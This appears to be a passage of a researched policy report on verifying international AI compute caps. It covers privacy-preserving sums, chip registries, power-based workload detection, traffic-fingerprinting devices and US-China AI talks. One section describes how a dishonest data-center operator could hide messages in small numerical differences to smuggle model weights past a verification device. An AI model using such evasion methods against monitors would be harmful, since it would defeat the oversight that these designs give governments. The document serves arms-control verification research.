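The closest cross-border trials come from official statistics. The UN PET Lab, named for privacy-enhancing technologies, began with trade data. If Canada sells wood pulp to Italy, both countries record the sale, and the two records should agree. The pilot tested whether statistics offices could look for mismatches without showing one another their data. According to an Economist article reposted by The Living Library, the researchers analyzed trade data from the United States, Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands.

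According to the British government's *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, the lab combined joint computation with differential privacy on a network built by the nonprofit OpenMined. It also tried a protected machine, made by the company Oblivious, that releases only the answers to queries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *UN Global Expo Highlights UN Privacy-Enhancing Technology Lab Participation* (2022) reports that the bureau's team demonstrated how researchers could compute on trade data they couldn't see.

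However, the trade figures were already public, and the UN PET Lab described its experiments as "using no sensitive data". The pilot therefore tested the software but not whether a government would release secret figures. An office also had little reason to enter a false number when anyone could look up the true one. The design is still useful for compute, because if two parties record the same transaction, a false entry by one will not match the other's record. A developer's own statement of how much compute it used in each country could serve as the second record.

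The lab's later work came closer to confidential data. OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* describes two tests in which national offices matched records, the first between Canada and Italy in February 2024 and the second between Canada and the US in May. The second returned only the number of matching records, 813. Each office had to set up the software in its own cloud environment, and the UN lab ran the gateway between them. Each office reviewed the other's program before running it and checked the result before releasing it, instead of splitting data into shares.

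Even these friendly governments left the use of real private data to the last of three phases, after a synthetic-data phase planned for 2025. Their method would also work less well under a cap, because D could approve the program and still change the answer before releasing it.

The Estonian study of tax and education records did use real confidential data. Like the example, it had three custodians: the state's information-system authority, the finance ministry's IT center and Cybernetica. Since all three were Estonian, the study didn't show what happens if one custodian's government orders that custodian to stop.

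### What JOCONDE shows about preparation

JOCONDE, which is meant for repeated use by many organizations, possibly in different countries, gives a better idea of the preparation needed. Cybernetica says the project ran from April 2024 to March 2026 and produced seven deliverables, including a legal analysis, rules for governing the system and a small prototype. The project produced evidence that the design was feasible, but left building the production system to future projects.

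Most of this effort went into deciding who may do what. An organization has to prove its identity, accept the system's rules and obtain credentials before it can join. It then has to sign each calculation it takes part in. Talviste argues that starting from scratch for every pilot is wasteful and that a shared system spreads the cost. The argument is even stronger for compute reporting, because the same states would repeat the same calculation every quarter.

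Cybernetica reports that the legal analysis found the design helpful for complying with EU data-protection law. The analysis assessed the system against EU rules, so it is little help in judging whether China would let an operator send shares to an American authority. Cybernetica's announcement gives no running times or costs, and the company, as the contractor, has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

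The security design must keep the data secret even if two of the three organizations running the machines collude or suffer a break-in. The governance requires more trust, because Eurostat would admit members, approve each calculation by default and be able to stop any of them. It could also supply data, receive results and run one of the machines. European statistics offices may accept that from Eurostat, but neither the United States nor China would accept it from the other. In a compute agreement, these powers would have to go to the international body or to several governments acting together.

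### Satellite operators that won't share their orbits

Satellite companies are closer to rivals. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, explain that operators keep their satellites' paths private, which makes collisions harder to prevent. According to Scientific American, DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams of cryptographers in 2010 to work on the problem. Each operator would load its data into its own software, and the programs would exchange messages under public rules to compute the probability of a collision. Because the rules are public, each operator could write its own program instead of trusting a rival's.

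*Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that the calculation is feasible. Kamm and Willemson first had to build secure versions of addition and multiplication for numbers with a decimal point, and then of square roots, exponentials and other functions. They ran the calculation on Sharemind, the same system the Estonian study used.

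Adding compute reports is far simpler. The four operators send 12 shares and the custodians announce three sums. Even a hundred operators would send only 300. The amount of calculation is therefore unlikely to prevent a compute-reporting system from working, even if the states want only a yes-or-no answer.

The satellite case is less encouraging about whether governments will report honestly. Two operators whose satellites collide may both lose them, so each has a strong reason to enter its true orbit, whereas a government that wants its developer to exceed the cap has a reason to enter a false figure.

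## Using the total to verify an international compute cap

The four states capped all the compute one developer used in a period, so the total of 109 units was enough to show a breach. An international compute cap could instead apply to a single training run or to a whole country. The total of 109 would then be much weaker evidence of a breach, or the states would have to add up different figures.

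### A run, a developer or a country

A cap on training runs limits how much compute goes into one model. To check compliance, a verifier must add up all the jobs that belonged to the same run and leave out the rest, which is the problem Seferis and Fist tried to solve. A developer's total also includes its other runs and inference. Suppose the cap is 20 units per run, and a developer used 109 units: 15 on each of four runs and 49 on inference. The developer has complied, even though its total is more than five times the cap.

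The total can still show that a developer complied with the cap. If a company used only 18 units in the past two years, none of its runs in that time can have exceeded 20 units. Small developers could prove their compliance this way without letting anyone look at their work. The largest developers never could, because at the speed assumed earlier, a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 uses 20 units in about eight hours.

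A cap on a developer needs the total that the four states calculated.

A cap on a country can cover either the compute used on its territory, whoever the customer is, or the compute used by its own developers, wherever the chips are. Suppose a second developer, headquartered in C, used 10 units in A, 5 in B, 50 in C and 15 in D.

| State | Done on its territory | Used by developers headquartered there |
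|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 109 |
| B | 36 | 0 |
| C | 74 | 80 |
| D | 27 | 0 |

With a cap of 100 units per country, all four states comply if the cap applies to compute within each state's territory. Each state can calculate its total from its own operators' reports without a cross-border sum, although the other states still have to believe the result. If the cap applies to compute used by each state's developers, state A exceeds it, which can only be detected with a cross-border sum. Compute that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia would count toward Malaysia's limit under a territorial cap and toward China's under a developer-based cap. A territorial cap also gives developers a reason to move work to countries that are far below their limits.

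### A draft treaty that limits single runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join.

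The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is one unit in the four-state example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones don't. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because many of these were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and anyone can download them. These limits are low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use.

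All of these limits apply to single runs. The draft doesn't limit the total compute a developer or country uses, and companies could keep running existing models for their users.

Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the host state must report the training code, the data and the expected compute to a new organization, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The organization then passes everything it receives or produces to the US and Chinese governments. B and D would therefore have to show both governments the kind of information that secret sharing is meant to protect.

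A developer's total would add little to this system. By the draft's calculation, 100,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so a quarterly total would arrive weeks too late to stop a forbidden run. The total also wouldn't separate that run from the far larger amount of permitted inference.

### What 16 chips can do

The draft also requires states to register clusters of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and states must update it every 90 days. The chips must be kept in declared facilities that inspectors can enter.

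A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year and take five years to reach the limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization.

Many such clusters together are a bigger problem for a cap on a developer's total. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year each, 500 clusters of 16 chips would do 100 units, the four states' entire limit. None of those 8,000 chips would appear in the register. The draft forbids owners from breaking up or networking small clusters to get around the rule, but inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce this.

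### Where the other proposals add figures up

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, don't propose a particular limit. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, asks how states could check any rule on AI that uses thousands of chips for months. It divides the work into four tasks:

1. Check that the declared work took place as the operator described it.
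2. Check that the declared models, data and code meet the rules.
3. Check that known data centers did nothing else.
4. Check that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

They describe six layers of verification for these tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence services. Each layer should be able to expose cheating even if the others fail.

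Their sensor layer compares the sum of all declared jobs at a data center with the amount of compute that the sensors indicate. In a table with a row for each data center and a column for each developer, this checks the sum of a row, while the four states want the sum of a column. The two fit together well because, if inspectors have confirmed every row, an operator can falsify a developer's column only by crediting its compute to another customer at the same site.

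In the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, the Prover gives the Verifier evidence about its data centers. The jointly verified data center they propose could also easily add up four compute figures.

| Proposal | What states or operators report | To whom | What gets added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Planned runs above 10^22 FLOP, and clusters larger than 16 H100s | Coalition Technical Body, then the United States and China | Compute within one training run |
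| Baker and colleagues | Declared models, data, code and uses of compute | The states checking compliance, preferably without exposing the contents | All declared work at one data center |
| Harack and colleagues | Evidence about the Prover's AI activities | The Verifier | Whatever the agreed calculation requires |

None of the three is built around one developer's total across several countries. Their main concern is whether a declaration is true.

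### What the sum leaves unchecked

Adding up compute reports doesn't complete any of the four tasks that Baker and colleagues list. In the earlier example of a false report, D's operator supplied 12 units and declared only 2. If inspectors visit the site, the operator has to explain what its chips were doing the rest of the time, and each possible explanation requires a different check.

| What the operator says about the missing 10 units | What could expose the lie |
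|---|---|
| The chips stood idle | Power readings |
| A customer that doesn't exist used them | Repeating a sample of the customer's supposed work |
| Another real customer used them | That customer's own records |
| The site has fewer chips than people think | Sales records or a physical count |

If the developer used an undeclared data center, there would be no operator's report to question, so inspectors would first have to find the building.

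### Counting the chips

Inspectors can use a chip inventory to calculate the most compute each site could supply, such as 31 units a quarter for D's 4,000 H100s, and ask the operator to account for all of that compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator and update the entry after every sale. Scher and colleagues propose comparing these declarations with manufacturers' sales records, which could also reveal purchases by a secret government project.

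How well this works depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues say that a data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. D's site, with 4,000, falls in the uncertain range. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the site needs about 3 megawatts plus cooling, as much as an ordinary factory could use.

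The draft treaty gives states 120 days to find and register all their clusters. But under the timetable in its appendix, they aren't expected to finish registering clusters of 16 chips until the second year. In the meantime, the states would know the ceiling for large sites but not for small ones.

Smuggled chips could make the total far too low. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The estimate is very uncertain, but even 100,000 H100s could do 100 units in 29 days. An error of that size would matter more than any disagreement about utilization or synthetic data.

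Under the draft, a state that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. However, that decision requires consensus in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A compute agreement that relied on such inspections would need a different voting rule.

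Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use power readings to tell whether the chips were busy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test of whether a facility has replaced its declared inference with training. In its model, training makes the power rise and fall 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The test must allow for an operator who controls the load and may try to disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training that the experimenter hid in work declared as inference.

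Both lines of research would help most with a cap on training runs, where the type of work matters. For a cap on all of a developer's compute, inspectors would mainly want to know how much calculation the chips did. Power use is only a rough measure of this, because a badly written program can use a lot of electricity for few useful operations.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors could also record a data center's traffic with the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this purpose that wouldn't show the inspectors the traffic itself. It relies on *hashes*, short digital fingerprints that anyone can calculate from a piece of data but that can't be turned back into it. The process has four steps:

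1. The device sits on every cable between the chips and the outside world. It overwrites details of each message that the operator could use to smuggle out information, such as freely chosen numbers in its header, and it sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a code.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the Verifier.
3. The operator stores the contents.
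4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator must send the matching contents to a separate secure facility, which repeats the calculation and checks that it gets the same output.

The operator and the Verifier each supply some of the components. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side can see what the other's components send but cannot change it. The two sides also generate the necessary random numbers together, using sealed commitments like those in the custodians' key generation. Therefore, neither side has to trust a processor the other made.

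The Verifier only needs to check a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much traffic there was. If one in a hundred is false, 300 checks are enough for a 95% chance.

No one has tested the whole device on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in Python but acknowledge that they have yet to validate it in practice. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built several of the components at that speed, so the gap may be due more to Python than to the design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration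 device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The other figures are estimates too. In the worst case, an operator with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

The most serious weakness is in the output of the AI models. Repeating a calculation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same answer, so the Verifier has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest operator could hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips, running at full capacity, could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes calculations exactly repeatable would remove much of this weakness, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has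 published such software for a model it runs at scale.

A more basic limitation for a compute cap is that the design records what the chips exchanged with the outside world, not how much they calculated. A training run can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but a developer breaks a compute cap by doing the calculation, even if the model never leaves. They argue that enough successful checks would show that the chips had no time for anything else. That argument works only if the Verifier also knows how many chips there are and how much they can calculate. Their design doesn't cover hidden data centers.

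### Running sampled work again

Repeating some of the declared work lets inspectors estimate how many FLOP the recordings represent. Suppose the developer declares a run of 60 units. Repeating a thousandth of it takes 0.06 units, which 1,000 H100s can do in about 42 hours. The inspectors can measure how much compute this sample needed and use that to estimate the total for the run.

This would also make it harder to hide compute use behind invented customers. If D's operator credits the missing 10 units to a customer that doesn't exist, it has to produce programs and data that take 10 units to run. If the secure facility finds that the work needs only 3 units, the operator still has to explain the other 7. It might say that the customer's program ran inefficiently. Inspectors would then need a good estimate of how fast the program should run on those chips, and Baker and colleagues list making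 such estimates among the unsolved research problems. They also call for tests that can recognize code and data made up to deceive inspectors.

Repeating the work requires the original data, the model and the exact software, all of which developers guard closely. The secure facility therefore has to keep them hidden from the inspectors and still produce an answer the inspectors believe.

### Whether inspectors still need a secret sum

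A secret sum is arguably redundant once inspectors have this much access. Inspectors who know how many chips D's site has, how busy they were and which customers used them can record that the developer used 12 units there. If they can do the same in A, B and C, they can add the four numbers on paper. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments would have all the necessary records, so a divided key would hide nothing from them.

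Defenders of the sum can reply that it could begin years before technical verification, since it needs a reporting duty, common definitions and fairly simple software. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chips with monitoring features that could withstand a hostile government. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that controls its staff.

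The sum also reveals less than an on-site inspection. An inspector may learn about a data center's layout, its other customers and its security, while a foreign custodian sees only a random number. Governments that would never admit foreign inspectors to a data center might accept the sum.

But the governments that most want secrecy also have the most reason to doubt one another's declarations. If C thinks A would misuse C's figure of 24, C is unlikely to trust A's figure of 42. A state that intends to cheat may even welcome a system that requires only declarations, because the official total would help hide its breach.

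An early declaration still has some value if the operator can't change it later. Suppose that in 2027 the operator in D publishes a sealed commitment to its false figure of 2, and inspectors get access in 2029. They can compare that figure with old electricity bills, sales records and the memories of former staff. Arms-control treaties have often started with declarations. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members supplied inventories of their warships and tonnage.

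Later, inspections could be combined with the sum. An inspector could check the figure at D's site and sign it without taking it out of the country. The operator would then split the signed figure into shares as before. A, B and C would learn the total and that an inspector had confirmed every figure, but they wouldn't see D's 12. This is worth doing only if the inspectors don't report everything to their own governments, so it would suit an independent inspectorate better than the American and Chinese inspectors in the draft treaty. As new training methods make it easier to spread one run across distant sites, inspectors at any single site will see less of the run, and somebody will have to combine their findings.

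The states could reasonably start with the sum to verify a cap on a developer's total compute, then add inspections as they become possible. If the cap is instead 10^24 FLOP per run, they would do better to focus on finding and monitoring the chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking about AI regularly, but the publicly reported talks had not produced a compute cap. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two countries should work together on AI development and governance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

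Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI. Later that month, Xi visited Washington. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't specify what these would be. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but didn't define it. The US government had tightened its limits on chip exports to China shortly before the meeting, and its new rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day.

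The two governments can limit compute without first defining superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but they write their limits in FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. The governments do need to agree on what counts as a training run or a developer, and the reports of the summits mention no such discussion.

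Scher and colleagues also sketch how two rivals might work up to a treaty, though they don't think the political will for one exists yet. The governments would start by issuing a joint declaration and sharing limited information about chips. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. The incident channel resembles part of this second stage. A secret sum could replace some of the yearly reports for governments that don't want to disclose each site's capacity.

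The dispute over chips would make even that difficult. Before the November meeting, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested keeping chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere, TAG24 reported. A compute total would bring them back in, because it would include chips that Chinese developers rent in Southeast Asia, a practice the United States is trying to restrict. The Chinese government could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted the figures to enforce its export controls. The two governments could avoid this at first by adding up compute only for developers from other countries. This would fit Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but it would leave out the developers that each government worries about most.
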